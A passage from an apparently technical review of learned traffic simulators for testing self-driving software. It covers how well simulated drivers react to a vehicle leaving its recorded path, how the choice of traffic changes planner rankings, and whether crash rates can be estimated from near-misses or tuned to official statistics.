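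In one of Liang's examples of SMART failing, cars facing north and south at a large junction waited almost 50 seconds while others crossed. When they moved off, the left-turning cars did not give way to oncoming traffic, and several collided. Drivers in SUMO give way by rule. They may also have had an easier task, because WOSAC provides only the first second of each traffic light's state, and Liang's converter holds the last known state for the rest of the run. If the 60-second runs used the same converter rule, no SUMO driver had to respond to a changing light.

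### An hour at one junction

*A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer test over a much smaller area. Its transformer, Enactor, drove all the vehicles at a junction with traffic lights for 4,000 seconds, with no separate vehicle under test. SUMO added new cars at a set rate, drove each one for its first few time steps and controlled the lights. In total 1,026 vehicles passed through, about seven at a time, and each stayed for 28 seconds on average. An error in one car's position therefore had only about half a minute to grow, unless it affected the cars queuing behind.

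This test compares Enactor with SUMO rather than with recorded traffic, because Enactor learned from six hours of SUMO's output. Enactor's average travel time was close to SUMO's, at 28.8 seconds against 28.2. Its vehicles ran 5 red lights in the 4,000 seconds, compared with at least 169 for an earlier model and none for SUMO. But Enactor's vehicles came within one second of a collision 366 times, against 32 in SUMO. At a second junction, with fewer lanes, the figures were 534 and 42.

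One of Enactor's inputs is the position of the rear bumper of the car ahead, which the network uses to determine where to stop. Ranjan and colleagues found that without this input, vehicles slowed for red lights but overshot the line, and they ran 199 red lights. Yet this version matched SUMO's distribution of speeds better than the full version did, and matched its travel times nearly as well. A simulator can evidently reproduce the flow of traffic through a junction even when its vehicles routinely run red lights.

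Ranjan and colleagues also trained Enactor on 54 minutes of video from a camera above a real junction and tested it on the next 6 minutes. After ten seconds its predictions were 2.0 metres off on average, compared with 3.6 metres for the best of three constant-speed baselines. They did not run a closed-loop simulation of the real junction, because a single recording contains no alternative future to compare it with.

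### How much of a city the models simulate

Tan and colleagues describe their goal as a generative simulated city, in which a vehicle can drive from any point to any other. In their experiments, SceneDiffuser++ follows one vehicle along a route and generates only the road users that this vehicle could detect, up to 128 at a time. Cars that drop out of range are removed, so a vehicle that drove round the block would return to different traffic. The model also can't simulate a jam forming or spreading beyond that range, which simulators such as SUMO are designed to do.

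The diffusion models also receive no destination, IDM heads for a random one, and Tan and colleagues did not measure whether or how quickly a vehicle arrived. Travel times therefore still have to be compared with those of human drivers, which is one of the reasons for simulating whole trips. The size of the extended maps limits how long a trip can last, since a vehicle driving at 10 metres a second on a straight road would leave the map in under two minutes.

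*OccSim* (2026) uses "city-scale" in a different sense, because it extends the streets more than the behaviour of the vehicles on them. It first generates a large static map, then uses a generative model to place vehicles at their starting positions. To check that the result works as a simulation, the paper moves the vehicles with classic hand-written rules.

Baidu's *Apollo World*, published in November 2026, comes closest to simulating a complete ride. The software that drives Baidu's robotaxis receives an origin, a destination and simulated camera and laser data, and must reach the destination without a reset. Apollo World adds traffic along the way. It uses the simulated sensor data to find road that the vehicle has already seen to be empty, and avoids adding cars there. New cars come out of side roads or from behind obstacles, and the model gives each one a short history so that its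 motion is consistent from the start.

Apollo World takes the number of new road users as an input. A tester can therefore run the same street with light or heavy traffic, but how realistic the density is depends on the setting. SceneDiffuser++ and InfGen instead learn how many road users to add. Apollo World also checks every movement for collisions, road departures and stalled cars, and hands control to a conventional planner when a movement fails. This should keep the simulation from breaking down on long rides. However, Baidu switched the planner off in its published tests of how agents move, so the results do not describe the traffic that a vehicle meets on a long ride with the planner on.

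Baidu compared generated road users with its own recordings, using 296,696 scenes. Speed and acceleration stayed within normal limits for 95.8% of generated road users and 96.3% of recorded ones. Pairs of road users came within half a metre of each other about twice as often in generated traffic (0.58% of pairs against 0.28%). When the model added cars to a scene that already had some, 3.9% of the moving ones faced the wrong way for their lane. Baidu gives no matching figure for recorded cars, though some probably face the wrong way too, since drivers pull out to pass obstacles. The agents' movement scored 0.7502 on WOSAC's realism measure, but Baidu tested them on its own scenes, so the score can't be compared with those on Waymo's leaderboard.

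These checks cover single scenes and a few seconds of motion. For whole rides, Baidu shows images from four routes near Hong Kong's airport and from one road at three levels of traffic, but gives no statistics. Its robotaxis had driven more than 390 million kilometres by October 2026, so it could compare simulated rides with real ones on the same routes, for example in how long they take and how often the vehicle brakes hard.

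## Whether simulated drivers respond when the tested vehicle departs from the recording

Suppose a recording shows a self-driving car leaving a ramp and pulling in ahead of a van, which slows. In the simulation, new software makes the car wait for the van to pass instead. A real van driver would then probably have kept going. If the simulated van slows anyway, both vehicles may end up waiting, and the test will count the delay against the new software, even though it would not have happened in real traffic.

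The recording shows only how the van responded to a car that pulled in, not what it would have done if the car had behaved differently. Montali and colleagues require simulated agents to respond to arbitrary behaviour by the tested vehicle, but a simulator can get a high realism score and still simulate the van's response incorrectly. It may have learned a coincidental pattern from the recordings instead of how drivers respond to each other, or it may control both vehicles and coordinate them in a way that two separate drivers could not.

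### A van that slows for an unseen reason

As an example with invented figures, suppose that half of all merges have a queue further down the road. The recording car's driver can see the brake lights, but the queue is too far away to appear in the dataset. With a queue ahead, the driver goes first in 80% of merges, and the van slows in 90% of cases whether the driver goes first or waits. Without a queue, the driver goes first in 20% of merges, and the van slows in 50% of cases if the driver goes first and in 10% if the driver waits.

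| What the merging car does | Van slows in the recordings | Van slows if new software always does this |
|---|---|---|
| Goes first | 82% | 70% |
| Waits | 26% | 50% |

In the recordings, 80% of the merges in which the car goes first have a queue ahead. In such merges, the van slows 90% of the time with a queue and 50% without one, so it slows in $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5=82\%$ of them overall. Software that always goes first meets a queue only half the time, so the van slows in $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=70\%$ of its merges.

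In reality, the tested car going first makes the van 20 percentage points more likely to slow, but in a model that matched the recordings perfectly, the increase would be 56 points. The simulated vans would give way to a pushy car too often, so pushy driving software would look safer than it is. More recordings of the same driver would not help, because the model already fits them.

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* gives a simple example of this problem. In one recording, a car slows, probably for something the sensors missed, and disappears from the data after about four seconds. When the token model CAT-K simulated the scene, the car also slowed, then stopped in the middle of an empty road. With CRAFT, which steers a model away from abnormal movements during the simulation, the car drove on at a nearly constant speed. The rollout with the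 unnecessary stop got a higher realism score (0.6120) than the one without it (0.5103).

Such stops are fairly common in CAT-K's traffic. To build CRAFT, the researchers ran CAT-K 32 times from each of 15,000 starting scenes and used a set of rules to label abnormal behaviour. The rules marked about 13% of road users' steps as abnormal, and 27% of those were stops with no vehicle ahead, no red light and no sharp turn, or nearly 4% of all steps. Some of these stops may have been reasonable, because the rules can't distinguish a pointless stop from one made to drop off a passenger.

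CRAFT brought traffic-light behaviour closer to the recordings. Somebody ran a red light or sat still at a green one in 20.7% of the recorded scenes, 36.5% of CAT-K's and 26.6% of CRAFT's. But CRAFT also lowered CAT-K's realism score from 0.7647 to 0.7189, mostly on the motion features. The researchers attribute the drop to the score rewarding copies of the recording. That explains the stopped car, but the closest of the 32 rollouts was also further from the recording, at 3.3 metres instead of 2.0, so some of the driving may have become less realistic. CRAFT's rules also don't contain the van driver's real response.

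### One model on both sides of the merge

A model that moves every vehicle can slow a van just before the tested vehicle pulls out in front of it, which makes the merge look safe even if the gap was too small. WOSAC prevents this by requiring that the tested vehicle's motion be sampled separately from that of the other vehicles.

Separate sampling does not correct the figures in the table, because the model of the other drivers is still learned from recordings in which the van slowed in 82% of the merges where the car went first. Replacing the tested vehicle's software does not change that percentage.

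Sampling the two vehicles separately still leaves a milder kind of cooperation. In WOSAC's tests, the entrant's own model usually controls the tested vehicle as well, so both vehicles drive in the same style and seldom encounter unusual driving.

Schofield and colleagues measured how much models depend on this. As described earlier, they simulated each scene twice, the second time with the tested vehicle on its recorded path, and counted a failure if the realism score dropped by more than 0.05. They tested three models on the road users that WOSAC normally scores:

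| Model | Realism score | Scenes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP, another learned simulator | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP had a higher realism score than TrafficBots but failed twice as often. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference between models to training. TrafficBots and GUMP learn from rollouts in which they control every road user, so their training never includes a vehicle controlled by anything else. SMART learns to predict each movement from the recorded past, in which every other driver was a real person.

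Two sets of SMART rollouts almost never differed by enough to count as a failure, so chance probably explains few of the other two models' failures, unless their scores are much noisier than SMART's.

Schofield and colleagues then retrained TrafficBots with what they call control dropout. During training, each road user had a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of the one the model generated. The failure rate fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, and the realism score fell slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655.

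However, the tested vehicle in this experiment does exactly what it did in the recording, so log replay would pass with no failures even though it never responds to anything. The experiment detects models that need to control both the tested vehicle and the simulated drivers, but SMART's 0.6% does not show that its drivers would respond well to a vehicle that did something new.

### Putting the tested vehicle on a new path

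Zhang and colleagues used ReactSim-Bench to test whether simulated drivers respond when the tested vehicle departs from the recording. For each scene, they used a planner to generate 16 possible paths for the tested vehicle. A program discarded paths that stayed close to the recording, left the road or ran into slow or stationary vehicles, and people checked the rest. In the final 2,636 scenes, the vehicle changes its timing in 937, its direction in 799 and its position across the road in 900.

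They retrained six models on the same nuPlan recordings and counted the simulated road users that hit the tested vehicle and were at fault. The table gives the number per 100 scenes, first with the model moving the tested vehicle and then with the vehicle on its new path:

| Simulator | Model moves the tested vehicle | Tested vehicle takes a new path |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | not tested | 98.3 |
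| CTG, an early diffusion model | 25.3 | 62.0 |
| VBD | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| MTR, a motion-forecasting model | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| SMART | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| CAT-K | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| TrajTok | 1.0 | 14.1 |

The learned drivers clearly respond. Cars controlled by SMART hit the tested vehicle 86% less often than cars replaying the recording did, but eleven times as often as when SMART controlled every vehicle. Part of that increase arises because Zhang and colleagues chose the tested vehicle's new paths to create conflicts.

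Matching the recordings closely was a poor predictor of how many collisions a model had on the new paths. MTR's simulated paths were 2.5 metres from the recorded ones on average and SMART's were 0.8 metres, yet the two had almost the same number of collisions. CTG matched the recordings better than MTR but had four times as many collisions.

In one scene, the tested vehicle leaves a ramp earlier than it did in the recording. When CTG controls the car behind, that car stays close to its recorded path and hits the tested vehicle. With CAT-K, the car brakes too little and also hits the vehicle, while with TrajTok it brakes in time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in the two collisions the simulated cars still tended to follow the recording.

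The test is harder than real driving in one respect. The tested vehicle follows a path fixed in advance and never reacts to other road users, so the simulated drivers have to resolve every conflict alone, whereas real driving software would often help.

In another respect it is too lenient, because it has no record of how people would have responded. It checks only for collisions, driving off the road or the wrong way, and movements that a car could not make. A simulated driver who always gave way would score well, although such drivers are the main flaw of rule-based traffic. Some of the manoeuvres that avoid collisions may also be physically impossible. SMART's vehicles accelerated or braked at more than 6 metres per second squared in 9.7% of steps, compared with 3.2% for TrajTok and 0.2% for the recordings.

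Zhang and colleagues found that replanning more than once a second generally reduced collisions with the tested vehicle, because the model received the vehicle's actual movements sooner. However, they cite earlier work in which WOSAC's realism score was better with more than two seconds between plans, because errors had fewer chances to accumulate. Choosing the interval by realism score would therefore produce simulated drivers that react late to the tested vehicle.

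### How the choice of traffic changes planner rankings

If simulated drivers respond differently, the software under test may also score differently. Two studies measured this on the same set of difficult nuPlan scenes, each comparing its traffic with nuPlan's usual IDM cars. Peng and colleagues built nuPlan-R, in which a diffusion model moves the road users that interact most with the tested vehicle and the rest replay their recordings. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) used SMART to move the surrounding traffic.

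The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, comfort and safe distances. It drops to zero for a serious failure, such as a collision that the planner caused.

| Planner | IDM traffic (Peng) | Diffusion traffic (Peng) | IDM traffic (Hagedorn) | SMART traffic (Hagedorn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 | 86 | 69 | 64 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 75 | 67 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid, rules and learning | 76 | 67 | 76 | 72 |
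| PlanTF, imitates recorded drivers | 60 | 73 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner, imitates recorded drivers | 69 | 76 | 68 | 63 |

The two studies report similar scores in IDM traffic, so they evidently ran nearly the same test. They disagree about which planner is better in learned traffic. Diffusion Planner scores about 8 points higher than PDM-Closed in traffic generated by Peng and colleagues' model, but 11 points lower in traffic generated by SMART.

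Peng and colleagues conclude that learned traffic evaluates planners that learn from data more fairly. Another possible explanation for their results is that most of their traffic still follows the recording, so a planner that drives like the recorded human meets few conflicts. The recorded path itself scores 17 points higher in their traffic, which fits this explanation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also object in *WorldOcc* that nuPlan-R's traffic only imitates recorded behaviour.

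SMART's traffic has a different weakness. To make the runs repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues had every simulated driver take its most probable movement. This removes variety and, as in the earlier example of a waiting car, can leave drivers waiting much longer than real ones would.

Hagedorn and colleagues found one improvement that does not depend on small differences in realism. An IDM planner scored 9 points higher in lane-change scenes when SMART, rather than IDM, controlled the surrounding cars. When both the planner and the surrounding cars use IDM, neither reacts to a vehicle in the next lane until it moves across.

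Planners can also adapt to the traffic they trained in. CaRL, which learned by trial and error among IDM cars, scored highest of the planners in SMART traffic on the difficult scenes, with 82 points. But in dense traffic that required a lane change, its score fell from 66 among IDM cars to 29 among SMART cars. That test had only ten scenes, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Both studies support their traffic models mainly by showing that they match the recordings better than IDM does. SMART's paths, for example, were 0.75 metres from the recorded ones on average, against 9.6 metres for IDM. This is good evidence about ordinary motion, but it does not show which study's drivers respond more like people.

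### Data that could settle the question

Researchers who generate driving video have the same difficulty. *ReactDrive* (2026) compares the simulated road users with the recording when the vehicle keeps to its recorded path. When the vehicle takes a different path, there is nothing to compare with, so the paper relies on people's preferences between videos. People can spot a car that ignores an obvious danger, but they would probably not notice a van that gives way in 82% of merges instead of 70%.

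A rule-based simulator such as CARLA could supply the outcomes missing from recordings, because a researcher can run the same scene twice and change the tested vehicle's behavior the second time. The two runs would show exactly how CARLA's programmed drivers respond in each scene, which could help test whether a model has learned to respond at all, but not whether it responds as human drivers do.

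Researchers could test real drivers on a closed track and decide by coin toss whether the merging car goes first or waits, so that an unseen queue could not influence the choice. But the drivers would know they were in a trial, and a track can reproduce only a few situations.

Recordings from a fleet that runs two versions of its software would be more useful. Suppose one version usually goes first at merges, the other usually waits, and the company assigns them at random to cars in the same city during the same weeks. Which version a van meets then doesn't depend on the queue ahead, so any difference in how often vans slow comes from the software. The company could train its simulator only on recordings of the first version, run the second version in it, and compare the predicted change in how often vans slow with the real change.

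For the invented merge, the real difference between always going first and always waiting is 20 points, and the simulator would predict 56. By a standard calculation, detecting a 20-point difference four times out of five would take about 95 merges with each version, and detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 1,500.

None of the experiments above makes this comparison, and it is unclear whether any developer has published one. Companies such as Waymo and Baidu have the fleets and simulators to make the comparison.

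## How often simulated traffic crashes, compared with real traffic

Police forces count crashes, so a tester can compare a simulator's crash rate with an official one. This is not possible for behaviour that nobody records, such as how often van drivers give way. Matching the official rate is difficult because the training data contains almost no crashes.

### How many crashes a model sees in training

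WOMD contains 574 hours of driving, or about 11,500 miles if the recording vehicles averaged 20 miles an hour, an assumed figure for city driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles for Michigan between 2016 and 2021. At that rate, 11,500 miles would contain 0.034 crashes. Most crashes involve two vehicles, so the chance that a recording vehicle crashed in the dataset is up to twice as high, or about 7%.

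WOMD also tracks the cars around the recording vehicle. If ten of them were moving at any time, the expected number of crashes among them would be about one-third. Waymo chose segments with close encounters, so the real number may be higher, but it would still be far smaller than the thousands of false collisions in the labels.

A token model can produce far too many crashes and still fit its training data almost perfectly, because crashes barely affect its training loss. At Michigan's rate, a car has about a 1 in 100 million chance of crashing in any half-second step. If a model makes crashes 100 times too likely, its average loss per step rises by about one millionth. In the earlier example of a car at a junction, uncertainty about whether the car turns or goes straight adds more than 1 to the loss per step.

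Benchmarks also would not reveal a large excess of simulated crashes. A real car's chance of crashing in an eight-second scene is at most about 1 in 4 million, while Cornelisse found apparent collisions in 4.2% of WOMD's recorded paths. If simulated drivers crashed 1,000 times as often as real ones, that would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the 4.2%.

Records of real crashes include structured reports, reconstructed paths and videos, but only a small part of this material contains complete and consistent trajectories, according to Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*. They consider these records too sparse and uneven to train a general crash generator.

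### Estimating crashes from near-misses

Traffic engineers have a similar problem because a junction may have only one crash a year. After changing its layout, they can wait several years to learn whether it has become safer. Near-misses are much more common, and engineers can use extreme value theory to estimate crash frequency from them. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

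Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested whether simulated near-misses can be used to predict how often crashes happen. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each of five four-arm junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, using a learned model and a rule-based one. Both models had to match the number of vehicles that sensors counted between 8 and 9 on weekday mornings.

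The learned model was Control-ITRA, which the company Inverted AI trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The rule-based model was the Wiedemann model, a car-following formula that the researchers ran in SUMO with its default settings.

The researchers measured near-misses by time to collision. The usual version suits one car following another, but at a junction cars approach each other at all angles. They therefore drew a line from each corner of one car's box, in the direction of that car's velocity relative to the other car, and measured the shortest distance along these lines to the other car's box. They divided that distance by the relative speed to get the time to collision, so a distance of 12 metres and a relative speed of 15 metres a second give 0.8 seconds. They kept the smallest value for each encounter.

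Extreme value theory then extends the pattern of near-misses to crashes. Let $X$ be the smallest time to collision in an encounter with a minus sign in front, so that larger values are more dangerous and zero is a crash. The method keeps only encounters above a threshold $u$, such as −1.6 seconds. If the threshold is high enough, the amounts by which they exceed it approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

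$$\Pr\left(X-u>y\mid X>u\right)=\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ determines how far encounters typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the more extreme ones become rare. A crash is an encounter that exceeds the threshold by $-u$, so its probability $R$ and the yearly number of crashes $N$ are

$$R=\left(1-\xi\,\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},\qquad N=R\,\frac{T}{t}$$

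where $T$ is the number of hours in a year and $t$ the number of hours simulated.

The researchers compared the estimates with police records of crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023. They fitted the distribution to each one-hour run and averaged the five results, then fitted it again to all five runs combined. They also counted the crashes the learned model itself produced and scaled the count up to a year.

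| Junction | Recorded crashes a year | 95% confidence interval | Learned near-misses, separate runs | Learned near-misses, pooled | Learned model's own crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.21 to 2.92 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.21 to 2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.08 to 2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| D | 2.67 | 1.15 to 5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.01 to 1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

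Estimates from the learned model's near-misses fell inside the confidence interval at all five junctions with separate runs and at three with pooled runs. The rule-based model's near-misses gave an invalid fit at four junctions and an estimate of zero at the fifth.

### How strong the Leeds result is

The intervals are wide because the records contain only 17 crashes at the five junctions in three years. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also fall inside all five intervals. Estimates from the learned near-misses were off by an average of 0.61 crashes a year with separate runs and 0.56 with pooled runs. Guessing one crash a year at every junction would have been off by an average of 0.53. Both guesses benefit from hindsight, but they show that a single number applied to every junction can match these records.

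Unlike a constant guess, the learned model can rank the junctions, and it did so fairly well. With separate runs, its estimate was highest for junction D, where most crashes happened, then A and B, then C and E. A random order would separate the junctions into these groups one time in 30. Ranking them by traffic volume might have worked as well, since busier junctions tend to have more crashes.

The individual estimates are fragile. For junction A with pooled runs, the study gives a threshold of −1.6 seconds, a scale of 0.58 and a shape of −0.34, so

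$$R=\left(1-\frac{0.34\times1.6}{0.58}\right)^{1/0.34}\approx0.00028$$

The five simulated hours are 1/1,752 of a year, so multiplying $R$ by 1,752 gives about 0.5 crashes a year. The published estimate is 0.72. Rounding explains the difference, because values of $\sigma$ and $\xi$ that round to the same two decimals give estimates from 0.16 to 1.07 crashes a year.

At junction C the estimate was zero for a different reason. The fitted $\xi$ was negative, so the distribution has an end point, at a time to collision of about 0.23 seconds. It therefore gives zero probability to closer encounters, including crashes, although the junction had two crashes in three years.

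The formula also appears to omit the number of encounters beyond the threshold. The expected number of crashes should depend on that count, because $R$ is the probability that one such encounter becomes a crash. The study multiplies $R$ only by $T/t$, and doing the same for junction A gives a figure close to the published one. If the count is missing, 50 encounters in the five hours would raise the estimate from 0.72 to 36 crashes a year, far above the interval. The study also raises its estimates by treating every hour of the year, including nights, as weekday rush hour. Until somebody repeats the calculation with the number of encounters included, the match with the crash records is weak evidence.

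In earlier work, researchers predicted crashes successfully with the rule-based Wiedemann model after adjusting it to recorded traffic at the junctions they studied. The Leeds team deliberately left it unadjusted, because an engineer planning a new junction has no traffic there to record. When they repeated the test with IDM, again with default settings, the estimates were still zero or invalid. The result supports learned models over unadjusted rule-based models, but it does not show whether they are better than rule-based models adjusted to recordings of the junction.

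The researchers also compared both models with traffic recorded elsewhere. The learned model's times to collision were closer to the recorded ones than the Wiedemann model's, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.025 against 0.106. However, the learned cars never drove faster than 10 metres a second (22 mph). The team tested only one learned model. They ran it in ten-second segments because Inverted AI designed it for runs of up to 20 seconds, so the test shows little about how near-misses would develop in a continuous run of several minutes.

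### Counting simulated crashes directly

The learned model's figures of 1,752 and 47,304 crashes a year are scaled up from 1 crash at junction C and 27 at junction D, in five simulated hours at each junction. At the crash rates recorded in real traffic, five hours at each of the five junctions would produce about 0.003 crashes in total. The learned model produced 28, nearly 9,000 times as many.

The real evidence that the model's crashes are unrealistic is the 27 at junction D. The zeros at the other three junctions are very weak evidence, because a perfect simulator would almost certainly have had no crashes in five hours either. The study would have scored that as a miss, since none of the intervals includes zero. A single crash would also have been a miss, because it scales up to 1,752 a year. Direct counting would therefore have produced a miss at every junction, however good the model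 was.

A fair crash count at junction D would require simulating almost four years of traffic, long enough to expect ten crashes. The learned model took about ten hours of computing for each simulated hour, so this would take 37 years without faster hardware or many parallel runs.

The crashes at junction D also cast doubt on estimating crashes from near-misses. The near-misses there gave an estimate of 2.11 crashes a year, or about 0.001 in five hours, but the same model produced 27. Extreme value theory treats a crash as a slightly worse near-miss, but most crashes in this simulator were evidently something else. Liu, Prato and Markkula conclude that the model learned near-misses from the many in its training data, which contained too few crashes for it to reproduce them. That is reasonable, though real crashes may also differ in kind from near-misses. For example, a driver who is looking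 at a phone may not brake at all, rather than braking late and just avoiding the hazard.

### Tuning a simulator to crash statistics

Researchers at the University of Michigan deliberately let simulated drivers make dangerous mistakes, and adjust how often until the simulated crashes match official records. Yan, Zou and colleagues first did this in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), for a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. They trained a transformer on vehicle paths from roadside sensors. Simulated vehicles controlled by such a network alone can crash far too often, so the researchers added two components.

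One component checks each 0.4-second predicted step for a collision. If it finds one, it lets the collision happen with a small probability that depends on the type of crash, such as rear-end or sideswipe. If it doesn't let the collision happen, it passes the step to the other component, a network that steers the cars apart.

The researchers set the probabilities in two stages. They began with the same acceptance probability $p$ for every type of crash, ran the simulation, measured its crash rate $c$, and updated $p$ with the real rate $c^{\text{real}}$:

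$$p_{\text{new}}=p\,\frac{c^{\text{real}}}{c}$$

If the simulation crashed three times as often as real traffic with $p=0.03$, the next value of $p$ would be 0.01. They repeated this until the rates agreed, then adjusted the acceptance probability for each crash type separately. If rear-end crashes made up 20% of the simulated crashes but 40% of the real ones, their probability would double.

After about 15,000 simulated hours, the simulator had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in the records. The researchers had tuned the simulator to match this rate, so the agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked. Results for quantities they did not tune are more informative. The severity of the simulated crashes, measured by the change in speed on impact, had a distribution similar to that in police reports. The distribution of post-encroachment time, the interval between one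 vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, was also similar to that in roadside recordings.

These results are good evidence for one roundabout, but the simulated crashes still begin as errors by the network. Yan and colleagues explain that the network predicts dangerous situations poorly because it was trained almost entirely on normal driving. Tuning selects the right number and mix of these errors, but it does not make a simulated driver's behaviour in the seconds before a crash more like a person's. The researchers found three simulated crashes similar to videos of real ones, but three chosen examples are weak evidence about the rest.

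### From one roundabout to a test course

For larger areas, the Michigan group built the simulator *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It gives each type of dangerous behaviour a triggering condition and a probability. For example, a rear-end hazard could become possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a car that is at least 5 metres a second slower. Ordinary traffic follows probabilities estimated from recorded driving.

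Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe how the current version makes drivers err. They start from a survey of real crashes that attributes 41% to drivers failing to notice something, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor vehicle control and 7% to sleep. At every step, each simulated vehicle has a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a certain time, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in, a car running a red light, or a collision during a left turn.

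Ignoring a nearby road user closely resembles failing to notice them, but it differs from other errors. A driver who misjudges an oncoming car's speed may still brake halfway through the turn, while one who ignores the car will not react until the lapse ends.

To tune the errors, the researchers estimate how many crashes of type $k$ each error $i$ causes, $A_{k,i}$, and look for factors $I_i$ by which to multiply the probabilities of the errors. The factors should bring the simulated frequencies as close as possible to the real ones, $R_k$:

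$$\min_{I}\;\sum_k\left|\sum_i A_{k,i}I_i-R_k\right|,\qquad 0.5<I_i<2$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that ignoring the car ahead causes 1.0 rear-end and 0.1 angle crashes per million simulated miles, and ignoring a crossing car causes 0.2 and 0.6. The simulated totals are then 1.2 rear-end and 0.7 angle crashes. If the real rates are 1.65 and 0.60, the program makes ignoring the car ahead 1.5 times as likely and ignoring a crossing car 0.75 times as likely. Crashes do not rise exactly in proportion to errors, so the researchers rerun the simulation with the new probabilities and repeat the adjustment.

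They applied this to a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has an urban main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The simulation had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the Michigan data. Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that the mix of crash types and the kinds of road where they happened closely matched Ann Arbor's records. An earlier version of the assessment, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), gives the same two crash rates, so the 2026 figures are not a second test.

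### How much of the agreement comes from the tuning

The tuning directly reduces the gap between simulated and real frequencies for each crash type, so it should produce a close match by type and in the total crash rate, which is the sum over the types. The match by kind of road is only slightly more independent of the tuning. A car can run a red light only where there are traffic lights, for example, so a simulator with the right types of crash will also tend to have them on the right kinds of road.

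The target crash rate may be too low for Mcity. It is the Michigan average of 3.00 crashes per million miles, but Mcity packs many junctions into a small area. The Ann Arbor roundabout had 1.21 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, or about 195 per million miles. If 2% of the distance driven in Mcity were inside a roundabout that dangerous, those stretches alone would produce 3.9 crashes per million miles, more than the target for the whole course. Mcity's roundabouts may be much safer than the Ann Arbor one, which is among the worst in the state. Even so, real drivers on a course like this would probably crash more often than the Michigan average, so tuning the simulation to that average could make its drivers too careful.

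Simulated ordinary driving in Mcity is also largely unchecked against real traffic. The researchers show the range of simulated speeds, traffic densities and waiting times at lights, but say they have no real data to compare them with.

A more serious problem is that matching the crash rate among human drivers does not determine how often the tested vehicle will crash. For example, two hypothetical simulators could both match that rate, even if drivers have frequent, brief lapses of attention in one and fewer but longer lapses in the other.

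| Simulated drivers | Lapses per million miles | Crashes with human drivers | Crashes with an alert tested vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent short lapses | 10 | 3.0 (30% of lapses) | 0.1 (1% of lapses) |
| Rare long lapses | 5 | 3.0 (60% of lapses) | 2.0 (40% of lapses) |

Both simulators match the real crash rate of 3.0, but the tested vehicle appears 20 times safer in the first because it can steer or brake to avoid a crash in most short lapses by other drivers, while a driver who ignores it for several seconds may hit it whatever it does. Counting near-misses would help to tell the simulators apart, because the first has 3.5 times as many lapses that end without a crash. The Michigan tuning uses only crash frequencies, and the group's closest check on near-misses is the post-encroachment times at the Ann Arbor roundabout.

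Yan and colleagues mention that people may drive differently around a self-driving vehicle, which is another source of error. Crash records from before such vehicles were common cannot reflect that difference.

How much these errors matter depends on the vehicle under test. The Michigan group ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, for about 3,500 laps of the simulated course. The simulator produced dangerous situations more often than real traffic does, and the group corrected for this afterwards. Autoware had an estimated 3,010 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Even if the simulated drivers made mistakes ten times too often, Autoware would still look far worse than a human driver. For a vehicle about as safe as a human driver, a twofold error in how often the simulated drivers make mistakes could change which one looks safer.

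An independent check would be to tune the simulator on one set of crashes and predict another. The group could set the error probabilities from Ann Arbor's records, then run the simulator with another city's map and traffic to see whether it reproduced that city's crash rate and mix of crash types. A junction that a city has rebuilt as a roundabout would be a harder test, because the same simulated drivers would have to match the real crash rate both before and after the change.

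## Generating dangerous and rare situations on purpose

Even a simulator that matched real crash rates would be a slow way to find faults. At Michigan's rate of three crashes per million miles, a tester would have to simulate about 330,000 miles per crash, and the tested vehicle would spend most of that time following other cars or waiting at lights. Developers therefore also create dangerous scenes deliberately, such as a car cutting in sharply or turning across the tested vehicle's path.

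Hard scenes also make it easier to tell good driving software from bad. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng and colleagues ran five planners on ordinary scenes from the nuScenes dataset, then on more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenes they had generated from those scenes. On a normalized scale, the gap between the best and worst planners grew from 0.08 to 0.58.

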